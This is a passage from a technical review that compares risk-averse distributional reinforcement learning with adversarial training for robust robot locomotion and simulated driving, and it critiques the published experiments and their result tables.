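The cautious policy transferred well, even though the randomness in training did not include the new vehicles and drivers. But a level of caution that looks safe in one simulator may not be safe in another. In the turn, α = 0.6 led to collisions in at most 3% of trials in the original simulator, while the slightly more cautious 0.5 led to collisions in 24% in CARLA. Tang and colleagues did not run DDPG or the other baselines in CARLA, so the test shows a benefit only over less cautious settings of the same network.

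### Noisy torques

In 2020, Singh and colleagues tested risk-averse SDPG on three simulated walking tasks, BipedalWalker, HalfCheetah and Walker2d. To imitate imperfect motors, they added Gaussian noise to the torques during testing, at four levels including zero. They trained five agents per setting, tested each over 1,000 episodes and reported most of the results as curves.

In BipedalWalker, every risk-averse agent beat the risk-neutral one at every noise level. The best risk level was α = 0.9 in HalfCheetah (0.1 on the paper's reversed scale) and α = 0.5 in Walker2d. The paper identifies the best risk level for each task from the test results and gives no rule for choosing it in advance.

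The test noise resembles the exploration noise used in data collection, but the critic's targets leave that noise out. HalfCheetah and Walker2d are also close to deterministic, so caution about random returns is unlikely to explain the gains on these two tasks. This is an inference from the algorithm, since Singh and colleagues did not test what caused the gains.

The best risk-averse agents in HalfCheetah and Walker2d also outperformed the risk-neutral agent without noise. They may simply have learned to walk better, which would help at every noise level. There is some evidence of added robustness in Walker2d, where the risk-neutral agent was the most sensitive to noise.

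CVaR could improve learning in a deterministic simulator by making the actor less responsive to the critic's errors. SDPG lacks the second critic that other methods use to limit overestimation. If some of an action's 51 return samples are much too high, they raise its mean and make a risk-neutral actor favor that action. With CVaR at α = 0.9, the actor ignores the six highest samples, so these errors affect it less. CVaR may also steer the actor away from actions whose return samples vary widely, which are probably actions it has rarely tried.

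Chance could also explain the result, because with five agents per setting and several risk levels, the best level will look better than it is. BipedalWalker differs because its simulator generates new, slightly uneven ground for each episode, and the robot's sensors show only the part just ahead. This makes the return random even for a deterministic policy, so CVaR has some real risk to reduce.

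Testing a risk-neutral SDPG agent with two critics would help separate these explanations. If it matched the risk-averse agents, their gain probably came from less overestimation. Another useful test would add the noise to the next action in the critic's targets, so that the return distribution included the disturbance the policy later faces.

The theory behind worst-case policy gradients has a similar gap. Tang and colleagues prove their gradient formula only for deterministic policies and deterministic transitions, where there is no risk to avoid. They cite MuJoCo as an example of a simulator with deterministic transitions, but their driving simulator contains randomness.

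### A risk-sensitive critic with a different measure

In *Risk-Sensitive Soft Actor-Critic for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning under Distribution Shifts*, Enders, Harrison and Schiffer (2024) trained an agent with one spatial distribution of items and tested it with eleven others. The agent moves around a grid of 25 cells, collecting items that appear at random and disappear after ten steps. It receives a reward of −1 for each move and 15 for each delivery. A risk measure is better suited to this kind of shift, which changes the probabilities of familiar events, than to a new kind of disturbance.

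The agent has only five discrete actions (staying put or moving one cell in any of four directions), and its critic does not learn a return distribution. It aims to maximise the entropic risk measure

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta Z}\big]\approx\mathbb{E}[Z]+\frac{\beta}{2}\mathrm{Var}[Z]$$

A negative β makes the measure risk-averse, and the approximation holds for β near zero. Unlike a distorted mean, this measure can rank actions differently when the designer rescales all the rewards.

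Enders and colleagues compared the agent with a risk-neutral soft actor-critic and two simple ways to improve robustness. One replaces some item locations in the training data with uniformly random ones. The other keeps the bonus for random actions throughout training. They measured how much each agent improved on a greedy rule, as a share of the improvement by a risk-neutral agent trained on the new distribution:

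| Method | Share of the achievable improvement under changed item locations |
| --- | --- |
| Risk-neutral | 20% |
| Risk-averse, best β | 53% |
| Bonus for random actions, best setting | 60% |
| Altered training data, at least 40% of locations replaced | about 60–80% |

The risk-averse agent did better on the original distribution than both the risk-neutral agent and the agents with the lasting bonus. But the 53% is for β = −2, the value that performed best on the changed distributions, so it is an optimistic estimate for a β chosen in advance. With much stronger risk aversion, training became unstable and performance collapsed.

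The algorithm as implemented is also less risk-averse than its objective. The exact target averages over possible next states inside the logarithm, but a recorded step contains only one next state. Enders and colleagues use that single state and acknowledge that this biases the estimate. As a result, the critic does not account for risk from the environment. Suppose the next state is worth 0 or 10 with equal probability and the policy's next action is certain. The entropic value at β = −1 is 0.69, but the critic is trained on targets of 0 and 10 and learns their average, 5, as a risk-neutral critic would.

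The critic still penalises randomness in the policy's next action, which shrinks as the policy settles on one action per state. The improvement from 20% to 53% therefore can't come from caution about where items will appear. Enders and colleagues suggest, following earlier work, that penalising variance helps training reach a better policy. As in the walking tasks, a risk-averse algorithm generalised better for reasons that probably have little to do with random returns.

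### Quantile critics on legged robots

In *Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion via Risk-Averse Policy Learning*, Shi, Bai and colleagues (2023) trained a four-legged robot in simulation and added rare penalties to create the bad tail that its returns otherwise lacked. At each step where the robot tilted too far or a joint exceeded a limit on speed, acceleration or torque, it had a 1 in 10,000 chance of receiving a penalty of 20 to 150. A quantile critic learned the return distribution, and the policy maximised CVaR at α = 0.5. The researchers report that the policy helped a real Aliengo robot to cross difficult terrain, carry shifting loads and withstand pushes.

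Their explanation is that such rare penalties barely change the mean return but strongly affect the worst cases. That doesn't work at α = 0.5, because CVaR at this level can at most double the probability of any outcome, so the penalties can lower the score by at most twice as much as they lower the mean. The penalty for a joint that constantly exceeds its torque limit averages 0.015 per step, and is therefore at most 0.03 under CVaR, while the reward for following the commanded velocity is up to 5. Errors in the critic's estimate of the rare penalties could make the effect larger, but that would be a different explanation.

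Shi and colleagues also propose switching between a neutral and a cautious policy during use, based on the gap between the critic's upper and lower quartiles. This would avoid fixing one level of caution in advance. They chose this gap because outliers affect it less than they affect the variance. But a rare fall is such an outlier, and an event with a probability of 1% can leave both quartiles almost unchanged.

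Schneider, Frey and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Risk-Aware Quadrupedal Locomotion using Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, combined PPO with a quantile critic and mainly used the Wang measure, with shifts from −1.5 to 1.5. The shift is an input to the policy, so an operator can change it while the robot walks. They trained the policy in simulation on seven types of terrain and then commanded a real ANYmal, another four-legged robot, to climb steps at 1.2 metres per second. These are the numbers of tries, worked out from their percentages:

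| Policy | 27 cm step: refused | Failed | Succeeded | 41 cm step: refused | Failed | Succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk-averse | 2 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Neutral | 1 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Risk-seeking | 0 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 7 | 0 |

On the high step, which no policy could climb, caution prevented most of the failed attempts. On the low step, the risk-seeking policy succeeded most often and failed least often, although eight tries per policy is too few for a firm ranking. Caution therefore protected the robot mainly by making it refuse, which is useful only if the task is really beyond it. (The results label the risk-averse policy with a negative shift, but the formula makes positive shifts risk-averse.)

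In simulation, the risk-averse policy walked slowly down stairs with 25-centimetre steps and never fell, while the risk-seeking policy usually fell. However, the risk-averse policy did not attempt to climb a 55-centimetre barrier that the risk-seeking policy usually got over. In a separate test, more risk-averse settings generally produced higher returns, but Schneider and colleagues trained only one agent per method.

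The same study includes the risk-neutral DSAC of Ma and colleagues, which averaged a return of 21.1 and failed to learn a proper gait. PPO reached 27.9 and its quantile version 27.6. The settings came from earlier work that had tuned them for PPO, which may explain part of the gap. Among the versions of Schneider and colleagues' own method, the one with CVaR did worst. They suspect that ignoring part of the distribution made training less stable, which fits the failure of CVaR at 0.1 in Risky Ant.

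### Eight changes to one simulator

*Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (Zeng and Dixit, 2025) tests the broadest set of changed conditions. Its method uses CVaR but not a quantile critic. It maximises the mean return with PPO and penalises the policy if the CVaR of its returns falls below a threshold. The threshold follows a running average of the α-quantile of recent returns, so it rises as the policy improves. Because the objective includes the mean, the policy also learns from good episodes, which avoids the main weakness of maximising CVaR alone.

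They trained a simulated Unitree Go2, also a four-legged robot, on flat ground with random joint properties and random sensor noise. They used five levels of α from 0.05 to 0.75 as well as plain PPO, and trained ten agents for each. They then tested the agents under eight changes:

| Change at test time | Similar randomness in training? | Best policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drifting error in the measured velocity | Partly: noise without drift | α = 0.05 |
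| Joint commands delayed by 0.05 seconds | No | α = 0.05 |
| Rough ground, up to 10 cm | No | Low α |
| Random push every 5 seconds | No | Low α |
| Friction between 0.3 and 0.7 | No | α = 0.25 |
| Old sensor readings used 60% of the time | Partly: other sensor noise | α = 0.25 |
| Joint gain between 10 and 50 | Yes: between 22 and 27 | PPO |
| Ground tilted by 20 degrees | No | PPO |

When velocity readings drifted or commands were delayed, the policy at α = 0.05 had nearly twice PPO's mean return and CVaR. The advantage was that large in only these two of the eight unseen environments, although the abstract describes it as holding in unseen environments generally.

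Similarity to the training randomness did not predict where caution would help. The most cautious policy handled command delays best, although training had not included them, while PPO did best when joint gain varied over a wider range than in training. Zeng and Dixit explain PPO's lead by calling the gain and slope tests the closest to training, but training did not include slopes. Caution may have helped because a gait that avoids falls caused by sensor noise also tolerates other disturbances.

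They also tested three of the policies on a real Go2. A ramp and a patch of artificial grass with hidden soccer cones were both new to the robot:

| Policy | Flat ground: reward per second | Ramp: success | Grass: success | Grass: reward per second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| α = 0.05 | 1.05 | 55% | 85% | 1.01 |
| α = 0.25 | 1.31 | 70% | 60% | 1.14 |
| PPO | 1.35 | 30% | 55% | 1.09 |

All three policies always succeeded on flat ground, where PPO was the fastest. On the ramp, the policy at α = 0.05 took short steps and failed to climb in 30% of trials. At full speed on the grass, the same policy stopped advancing when a foot caught in a cone, while the policy at α = 0.25 stepped over the cones. The study reports 15 trials per setting, although percentages such as 55% and 85% would fit 20 better. Either way, the 40-point gap between α = 0.25 and PPO on the ramp is the most convincing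 difference, and the smaller ones could easily be due to chance.

No risk level was best everywhere, so Zeng and Dixit let the robot choose a policy while walking. A bandit algorithm tries each policy, tracks its rewards and increasingly uses the one that earns the most. Within about two minutes, it settled on PPO on flat ground and α = 0.25 on the ramp. On the grass, it ruled out α = 0.05, the policy that had stayed upright most often, because it earned less reward, a weakness Zeng and Dixit acknowledge. This method also requires the robot to try the riskier policies on the real terrain, where a fall may damage it.

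Zeng and Dixit tested a PPO agent with a quantile critic only under training conditions, at α = 0.25. It learned less from successful episodes than their own method did. Their results support CVaR as a training constraint, but they don't show how a policy that maximises a quantile critic's score would perform under delays or low friction.

### Choosing what to practise

A risk-averse critic can also influence training without making the policy risk-averse. In *Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion*, Ovinnikov, Sutter and colleagues (2026) trained a quantile critic to predict future safety costs, such as extreme tilting or contact between the robot's lower legs and the terrain. The method averages the two highest of the critic's 32 quantiles, which represent the worst outcomes because the critic predicts costs. Terrains and random events with high predicted costs then appear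 more often in training. The policy still learns with PPO and maximises the mean of its usual reward.

The researchers trained six simulated ANYmal agents with their new method and six with a curriculum that favours conditions in which the agent's performance is changing. On more difficult terrain, the new method succeeded in 95.2% of episodes and the curriculum in 93.8%. When the sensor noise was also doubled, the success rates were 92.5% and 91.2%. Both differences are less than two standard errors. The tests resemble training closely, since the first changes how often familiar terrain appears and the second widens an existing range of noise.

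The results on real robots were stronger. Ovinnikov and colleagues found an average of 63% fewer lower-leg collisions than with the other curriculum over three training runs, with a reduction in every run. The main comparison used a single tail level of 0.05. In principle, the method also avoids the refusals seen in merging cars and climbing robots, because the estimated tail affects only what the robot practises and gives it no extra reward for standing still.

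## Comparisons with policies trained against a disturbance adversary

A direct comparison would train one policy with a risk-averse distributional critic and another against a disturbance adversary on the same continuous-control tasks, then test both under changed physics. No published experiment of this kind has been found, although one may exist, perhaps in work on methods that learn from fixed datasets.

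The main papers on risk-averse critics used baselines that maximise the mean. Worst-case policy gradients were compared with DDPG, D4PG, C51 and PPO, while RDSAC and risk-averse SDPG were each compared with the risk-neutral version of the same algorithm. Singh and colleagues cite the 2017 adversarial method but do not use it as a baseline. Godbout and colleagues compared a learned adversary with a CVaR critic, but on a small grid with four moves. For robots, the nearest evidence comes from studies that compare an adversary with some other kind of risk aversion.

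### Training on imagined bad runs

In *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Foffano, Russo and Proutiere (2025) tested a CVaR-based agent, AD-RRL, on five MuJoCo tasks. The agent learns a model of the simulator and uses it to imagine runs that go badly. Training repeats four steps:

1. The policy acts in the simulator, and the agent records what happens.
2. The agent trains a diffusion model on the recordings. This network starts from random noise and removes the noise in small steps until a plausible sequence of ten states and actions remains. A second network predicts the total reward of such a sequence.
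3. The agent generates new sequences, but pushes each denoising step towards states with a lower predicted reward.
4. An ordinary actor-critic method trains the policy on these sequences.

The level α limits the push. With N denoising steps, noise covariance Σᵢ at step i and gradient gᵢ of the predicted reward, the agent shifts the mean of that step by −cᵢΣᵢgᵢ, where

$$c_i=\sqrt{\frac{2\log(1/\alpha)}{N\,g_i^{\top}\Sigma_i\,g_i}}$$

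Foffano and colleagues chose this size so that no sequence becomes more than 1/α times as likely as under the original model, which is the limit on CVaR's imaginary opponent. But they verify the limit only at the centre of the shifted distribution, and sequences further out can exceed it. In the simplest case, with one denoising step and a normally distributed total reward, the push at α = 0.1 lowers the mean by 2.15 standard deviations, while an opponent within the CVaR limit can lower it by at most 1.75. The push matches entropic value at risk and is about as severe as CVaR at α = 0.04.

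AD-RRL also differs from a distorted return critic because its critic estimates only the mean, and its caution comes from bad-tail outcomes in the training data. This difference probably matters most in deterministic simulators, where a correct return critic has no environmental risk to avoid. AD-RRL's diffusion model is imperfect and always leaves some spread in the next states, so it can still generate worse outcomes for training. The adversary also gets a new budget for each imagined sequence, which lasts only ten steps.

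The comparison included two other robust methods. M2TD3 extends TD3 to maximise return under the worst physics settings within a range that the designer chooses. CVaR-PPO keeps the CVaR of the return above a threshold while PPO maximises the mean. DR-PPO, a simpler baseline, trains PPO on randomly varied physics. PolyGRAD is the diffusion method that AD-RRL builds on, without the push towards low rewards. These are the returns under nominal dynamics, with standard errors over five runs, and the training times:

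| Agent | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker | Reacher | Inverted pendulum | Hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AD-RRL | 3,280 ± 14 | 4,126 ± 247 | 4,358 ± 187 | −4.0 ± 0.1 | 1,000 ± 0 | 92 |
| PolyGRAD | 3,347 ± 52 | 3,879 ± 626 | 3,489 ± 457 | −4.5 ± 0.1 | 1,000 ± 0 | 62 |
| M2TD3 | 362 ± 14 | 3,117 ± 55 | 2,948 ± 599 | −21.3 ± 5.8 | 635 ± 192 | 2–3.5 |
| CVaR-PPO | 2,596 ± 298 | 2,173 ± 423 | 2,164 ± 511 | −6.1 ± 0.3 | 980 ± 20 | 0.5 |
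| DR-PPO | 2,316 ± 482 | 2,429 ± 559 | 2,385 ± 589 | −15.8 ± 1.4 | 1,000 ± 0 | 0.5 |
| PPO | 2,999 ± 432 | 2,408 ± 546 | 1,894 ± 349 | −5.2 ± 0.6 | 1,000 ± 0 | 0.5 |

M2TD3 scored higher than CVaR-PPO on HalfCheetah and Walker and lower on the other three tasks. The two methods build on different algorithms, and the study includes no plain TD3 agent, so M2TD3's very low return on Hopper can't be attributed to the worst-case objective alone. The study does include plain PPO, and its returns are all within about one and a half standard errors of CVaR-PPO's, so the CVaR constraint did not clearly reduce nominal return.

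Training across a wide range of physics can substantially lower nominal returns, as it did on Reacher, a task in which a two-joint arm must touch a target. Foffano and colleagues varied motor strength tenfold, from 50 to 500, when training M2TD3 and DR-PPO. These two agents had by far the worst nominal returns on the task, and DR-PPO scored about 11 points below PPO, its base algorithm.

AD-RRL and PolyGRAD are the best-matched pair in the study. AD-RRL scored 67 points lower than PolyGRAD on Hopper and 868 points higher on Walker, but neither difference reaches two standard errors. Training on imagined bad runs therefore reduced nominal return little, if at all.

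To test robustness, Foffano and colleagues changed masses, friction, gravity or motor strength, depending on the task. They present the results only as curves, which show AD-RRL matching or beating the other methods in most conditions. On Hopper, PolyGRAD performed slightly better under nominal physics, but its performance fell more when the physics changed. AD-RRL also declined under extreme changes, such as a much heavier cart under the pendulum. Foffano and colleagues suggest this is because its imagined runs have to remain plausible under the training physics, so they rarely resemble such extreme conditions.

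AD-RRL's advantage over M2TD3 depends partly on the amount of training. All agents in the table trained for 1.5 million simulator steps. When the methods without a learned model trained for 3 million, M2TD3 matched AD-RRL on Walker under nominal physics and beat it under changed physics, but remained stuck on a poor policy on Hopper. AD-RRL also takes far more computing. It needed 92 hours on a cluster node with an A100 graphics processor, while M2TD3 needed at most 3.5 hours on a laptop. If simulator steps are fast, M2TD3 could train for much longer with the same amount of computing as AD-RRL.

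### Caution about the dynamics

*Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning* includes a closer match to an adversary that acts during an episode. Its method, RAMU, applies a distortion risk measure to possible dynamics instead of possible returns.

For each recorded step, RAMU invents five alternative next states. If s is the current state and s′ the recorded next state, each alternative is

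$$\tilde s' = s + (s'-s)(1+x)$$

where x is a random number between −0.2 and 0.2, drawn separately for each coordinate. If the step moved a walker's torso forward by 10 centimetres, the alternatives put it between 8 and 12 centimetres ahead. RAMU computes a critic target for each alternative, sorts the five targets and averages them with the Wang weights for a shift of 0.75. The worst target gets 46% of the weight and the best 6%, just as in the five-outcome example earlier.

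RAMU's critic outputs a single number and averages over chance within each possible model, so RAMU is not averse to ordinary randomness in the simulator. A return critic with a Wang score is averse to that randomness but does not account for the possibility that a torque moves the robot less than expected. RAMU also applies its risk measure again at every step, so its imaginary adversary can choose bad dynamics each time, which makes RAMU more like nested CVaR than whole-episode CVaR.

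The experiments used five tasks from the Real-World RL Suite, with a limit of 100 on the expected cost per episode. A walker incurred a cost, for example, when its joints moved too fast. Training used one simulator setting, with five runs of a million steps per task. The tests varied the length of the pole, the length of the walker's torso, or the density of the four-legged robot's torso.

The adversarial baseline used action-robust training. At each step there was a 5% chance that an adversary, trained to maximise cost, would choose the action in place of the policy. In a 1,000-step episode, it therefore chose about 50 actions. The tests left the adversary out. The table gives averages over all tasks and test settings, with reward and cost relative to ordinary safe training:

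| Training method | Policies within the cost limit | Reward | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary safe training | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| RAMU, plain average of targets | 74% | 1.05 | 0.67 |
| RAMU, Wang weights | 80% | 1.08 | 0.51 |
| Adversarial actions | 82% | 1.05 | 0.48 |
| Random physics, same property as in the test | 76% | 1.14 | 0.72 |
| Random physics, different property | 55% | 1.02 | 1.02 |

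RAMU and adversarial training performed about equally well overall. RAMU satisfied the cost limit more often on Cartpole Swingup and the two Walker tasks, while adversarial training did well on the two Quadruped tasks. Policies trained against the adversary earned less reward on Walker Run and Quadruped Run, which the study attributes to conservatism.

Most of RAMU's improvement came from random variation in the dynamics rather than risk aversion. Averaging the five targets equally raised the share of safe policies from 51% to 74%, and the risk-averse Wang weights added another six points. Any test of a risk-averse critic under changed physics needs a similar control, because added randomness could help even if the agent maximises the mean.

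Tuning may have favoured RAMU slightly. The researchers tried four sizes of random change on Walker Run and Quadruped Run, evaluated them under the test physics, and kept the one that balanced safety and reward well. They describe no comparable search for the adversary's 5% setting. The comparison also provides little evidence of how well adversarial training protects reward, because the adversary maximised cost rather than lost reward.

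Training with randomized physics worked well when it varied the same property that the test varied, but hardly worked when it varied another one. M2TD3 also requires the designer to choose which properties may change, so it probably has the same weakness. RAMU and action-robust training don't require this choice.

### The 2017 method and its successors

Pinto and colleagues changed mass and friction after training and reported that policies trained against force adversaries were more robust to these changes than ordinary policies. Pan and colleagues accept that the method gives some robustness, but object that the tests changed only a few properties, such as mass and friction.

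A 2026 benchmark by Wu and colleagues gives a less favourable picture of the field's progress. It compares the 2017 method with three successors, MixedNE-LD, CAT and QARL, and with their own method, RACER. MixedNE-LD adds noise to the updates so that training can escape poor equilibria. CAT strengthens the adversary on a hand-designed schedule. QARL starts with an adversary that acts partly at random and gradually makes it more rational. Wu and colleagues used soft actor-critic (SAC) as the base algorithm for all the methods and trained five agents per task with each.

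After training, Wu and colleagues froze each policy and trained a new adversary against it. The table gives the mean return and the standard deviation between runs:

| Method | Walker-Run | Hopper-Stand | Cheetah-Run | Cartpole-Balance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAC, without an attack | 261 ± 56 | 119 ± 160 | 275 ± 62 | 498.5 ± 0.3 |
| 2017 method | 258 ± 50 | 153 ± 112 | 268 ± 52 | 497.8 ± 1.2 |
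| MixedNE-LD | 233 ± 42 | 135 ± 215 | 227 ± 54 | 238 ± 180 |
| CAT | 229 ± 24 | 144 ± 71 | 193 ± 14 | 301 ± 21 |
| QARL | 254 ± 47 | 145 ± 196 | 293 ± 42 | 498.3 ± 0.6 |
| RACER | 300 ± 47 | 190 ± 191 | 310 ± 27 | 498.5 ± 0.3 |

Policies from the 2017 method scored about as high under attack as SAC policies did without an attack. This is a good result if the attacks were strong. But Wu and colleagues didn't attack the SAC policies, so the table can't show how much adversarial training helped. If SAC would also have kept nearly all its return under attack, the attacks were weak.

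The successors were not reliably better than the original. CAT did clearly worse on Cheetah-Run and Cartpole-Balance, so a gentler schedule for the adversary doesn't guarantee better results. RACER had the highest mean on every task, but its lead over the 2017 method on Walker-Run is only about 1.4 standard errors. On Hopper-Stand, the spread across runs is about as large as the mean or larger for most methods, including plain SAC, so the adversary isn't the only cause of instability there.

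Wu and colleagues also tested changed masses, friction and joint damping without an adversary. When they varied the strength of their critic penalty, the version without it, labelled QARL, averaged 214 on Walker-Run, 93 on Hopper-Stand, 233 on Cheetah-Run and 295 on Cartpole-Balance. The description of the test suggests that these figures are averages over the changed physics. If so, QARL's returns were lower under changed physics than under attack on all four tasks. On Cartpole-Balance, QARL kept almost all its return against a new adversary but lost about 40% of it under changed physics.

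This counts against the 2017 argument that modelling errors act like extra forces, but doesn't refute it, since the changes in physics may have been harsher than any disturbance the adversary could apply. It also means that a good score against an adversary is a poor substitute for a test with changed mass and friction.

The same tests show that these methods are hard to tune with five runs. Penalty strengths of 0.01 and 0.0001 raised the average on all four tasks, but 0.001, which lies between them, lowered it on all four. Chance explains this pattern more plausibly than any effect of the penalty.

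The strength of the adversary is a more serious problem. Pinto and colleagues warn that very large forces bias the training data towards extreme cases and make learning unstable. Pan and colleagues' adversary took only one action in eleven, but their driver still earned no reward if the adversary was present from the start, so they added it only after 550,000 steps.

The loss in nominal return is harder to determine. Wu and colleagues report no separate results under nominal physics, and the M2TD3 results lack a matching TD3 agent. The lower rewards with adversarial actions in Walker Run and Quadruped Run are consistent with a loss, but those adversaries' objective was to increase costs.

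### A risk-averse driver and a risk-seeking adversary

Adversarial training and risk aversion can also work together. In 2019, Pan and colleagues trained a simulated racing car to choose among nine combinations of steering and speed, using images of the road. Ten output branches of one network each estimated the value of every action, and the driver's score subtracted a penalty for disagreement between them:

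$$\hat Q(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}_k\big[Q^k(s,a)\big]$$

The constant λ was 0.1, and Qᵏ is the estimate from branch k. The adversary's score instead added the variance of its own estimates, which pushed it towards actions with uncertain consequences.

This variance measures uncertainty about the mean return, not the spread of returns. Suppose overtaking earns 0 or 10 with equal probability and the agent has done it thousands of times. All ten branches then estimate a return of about 5, so the action receives almost no penalty, even though its CVaR at level 0.5 is 0. A safe but unfamiliar action could receive a large penalty.

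The penalty also applies only while the driver collects training data. The training targets don't include it, and in tests the driver uses the mean of the ten estimates. As described, the trained driver is therefore risk-neutral, and the penalty can help only by changing the data the driver learns from.

Pan and colleagues compared six agents. A collision or getting stuck costs 2.5, so an average of −0.1 corresponds to one such event in about 25 episodes if each counts once. The table shows the best average penalty per episode for each agent. In the random and adversarial tests, another action interrupted after every ten of the driver's own:

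| Training | No disturbance | Random actions | Adversary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single network | −0.80 | −3.0 | −4.0 |
| Ten branches | −0.90 | −1.1 | −2.5 |
| Ten branches, random actions | −0.10 | −1.0 | −2.1 |
| Ten branches, adversary | −0.30 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Ten branches, random actions, risk term | −0.09 | −0.4 | −2.0 |
| Ten branches, adversary, risk terms | −0.08 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

When tested against the adversary, a driver trained with random actions scored almost the same with the risk term (−2.0) as without it (−2.1). For a driver trained against an adversary, the risk terms improved the score from −1.0 to −0.1. Even without any risk term, training against an adversary cut the penalty by about half compared with training with random actions.

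The final row changes both the driver, which avoids uncertain actions, and the adversary, which seeks them. The gain could come entirely from a better adversary, so the result doesn't establish that caution works best in combination with an adversary. The study has no cautious driver trained against an ordinary adversary, which would have separated the two effects. The test adversary also intervened on the same schedule as in training, so the trained drivers faced a familiar kind of disturbance. The table gives no spread between runs, and taking the best average makes noisy agents look better than they are.

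### The approaches side by side

The table compares methods that use a return critic and a distorted score, such as RDSAC, with policies trained against learned or worst-case opponents. "Measured" means the result comes from an experiment, though rarely one with a matched comparison. "Inferred" means the result follows from how the methods work.

| | Risk-averse return critic | Training against an adversary |
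| --- | --- | --- |
| Nominal return lost | Little in Risky Mass Point; severe for CVaR at 0.1 in Risky Ant (measured) | Very low return for M2TD3 on Hopper (measured); the share due to its worst-case objective is unknown |
| Perturbations withstood | Faster traffic and noisy torques in some tasks (measured); no built-in protection against changed mass or friction (inferred) | Changed body length, density, mass and friction, and new adversaries, to varying degrees (measured) |
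| Tuning effort | One main setting, but the best value varies by task (measured) | Strength, place and timing of the disturbance, and the balance of updates (inferred to be more work) |
| Stability | Narrow tails can stop the agent from learning the task (measured) | An adversary that starts too early can stop all learning (measured) |
| Computing cost | More critic outputs, but no second policy (inferred) | M2TD3 took four to seven times as long as PPO (measured); part of this is probably due to TD3 (inferred) |

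Return critics are simpler to train, and they are the natural first choice if a designer worries about rare events that the simulator already contains. For a robot whose body or physics may change, such as its mass or friction, the evidence of robustness is stronger for adversarial training, mainly because researchers have tested it under those changes. RAMU is a good alternative for such a robot if interventions during training would be dangerous or hard to arrange.

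### What a fair test would hold equal

A fair test would use the same base algorithm for every agent. SAC with two quantile critics would suit both approaches, since the actor could maximise either the mean or a distorted score such as CVaR. Training each version once with random pushes and once with a learned adversary would give four agents and separate the effect of caution from that of the adversary. The random pushes should have the same maximum force as the adversary's, and they would give the CVaR agent some risk to avoid in an otherwise deterministic simulator. A fifth agent trained without any pushes would show how much each addition lowers nominal return.

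The count of simulator steps should include those used to train the adversary. Otherwise, an alternating scheme like that of the 2017 method could use about twice as much experience. Researchers should also try the same number of hyperparameter settings for each method and choose among them using physics changes that don't appear in the final test. For example, they could tune on changed mass and test on changed friction and delayed motor commands.

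A force limit has no fixed equivalent CVaR level, so comparing the methods at one arbitrary setting each would not be very informative. It would be better to train each method at several strengths and compare policies that lose the same share of nominal return, say 5%. The results should include the mean return, the return in the worst tenth of episodes and the share of completed tasks. Every policy, including the ordinary SAC policy that Wu and colleagues left out, should be tested against a new adversary.

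Five runs per method are probably too few to reliably detect a difference of 40 points. If the standard deviation between runs is 50, about what Wu and colleagues found on Walker-Run, it takes about 13 runs per method for a true difference of that size to equal two standard errors, and about twice as many to detect it reliably.
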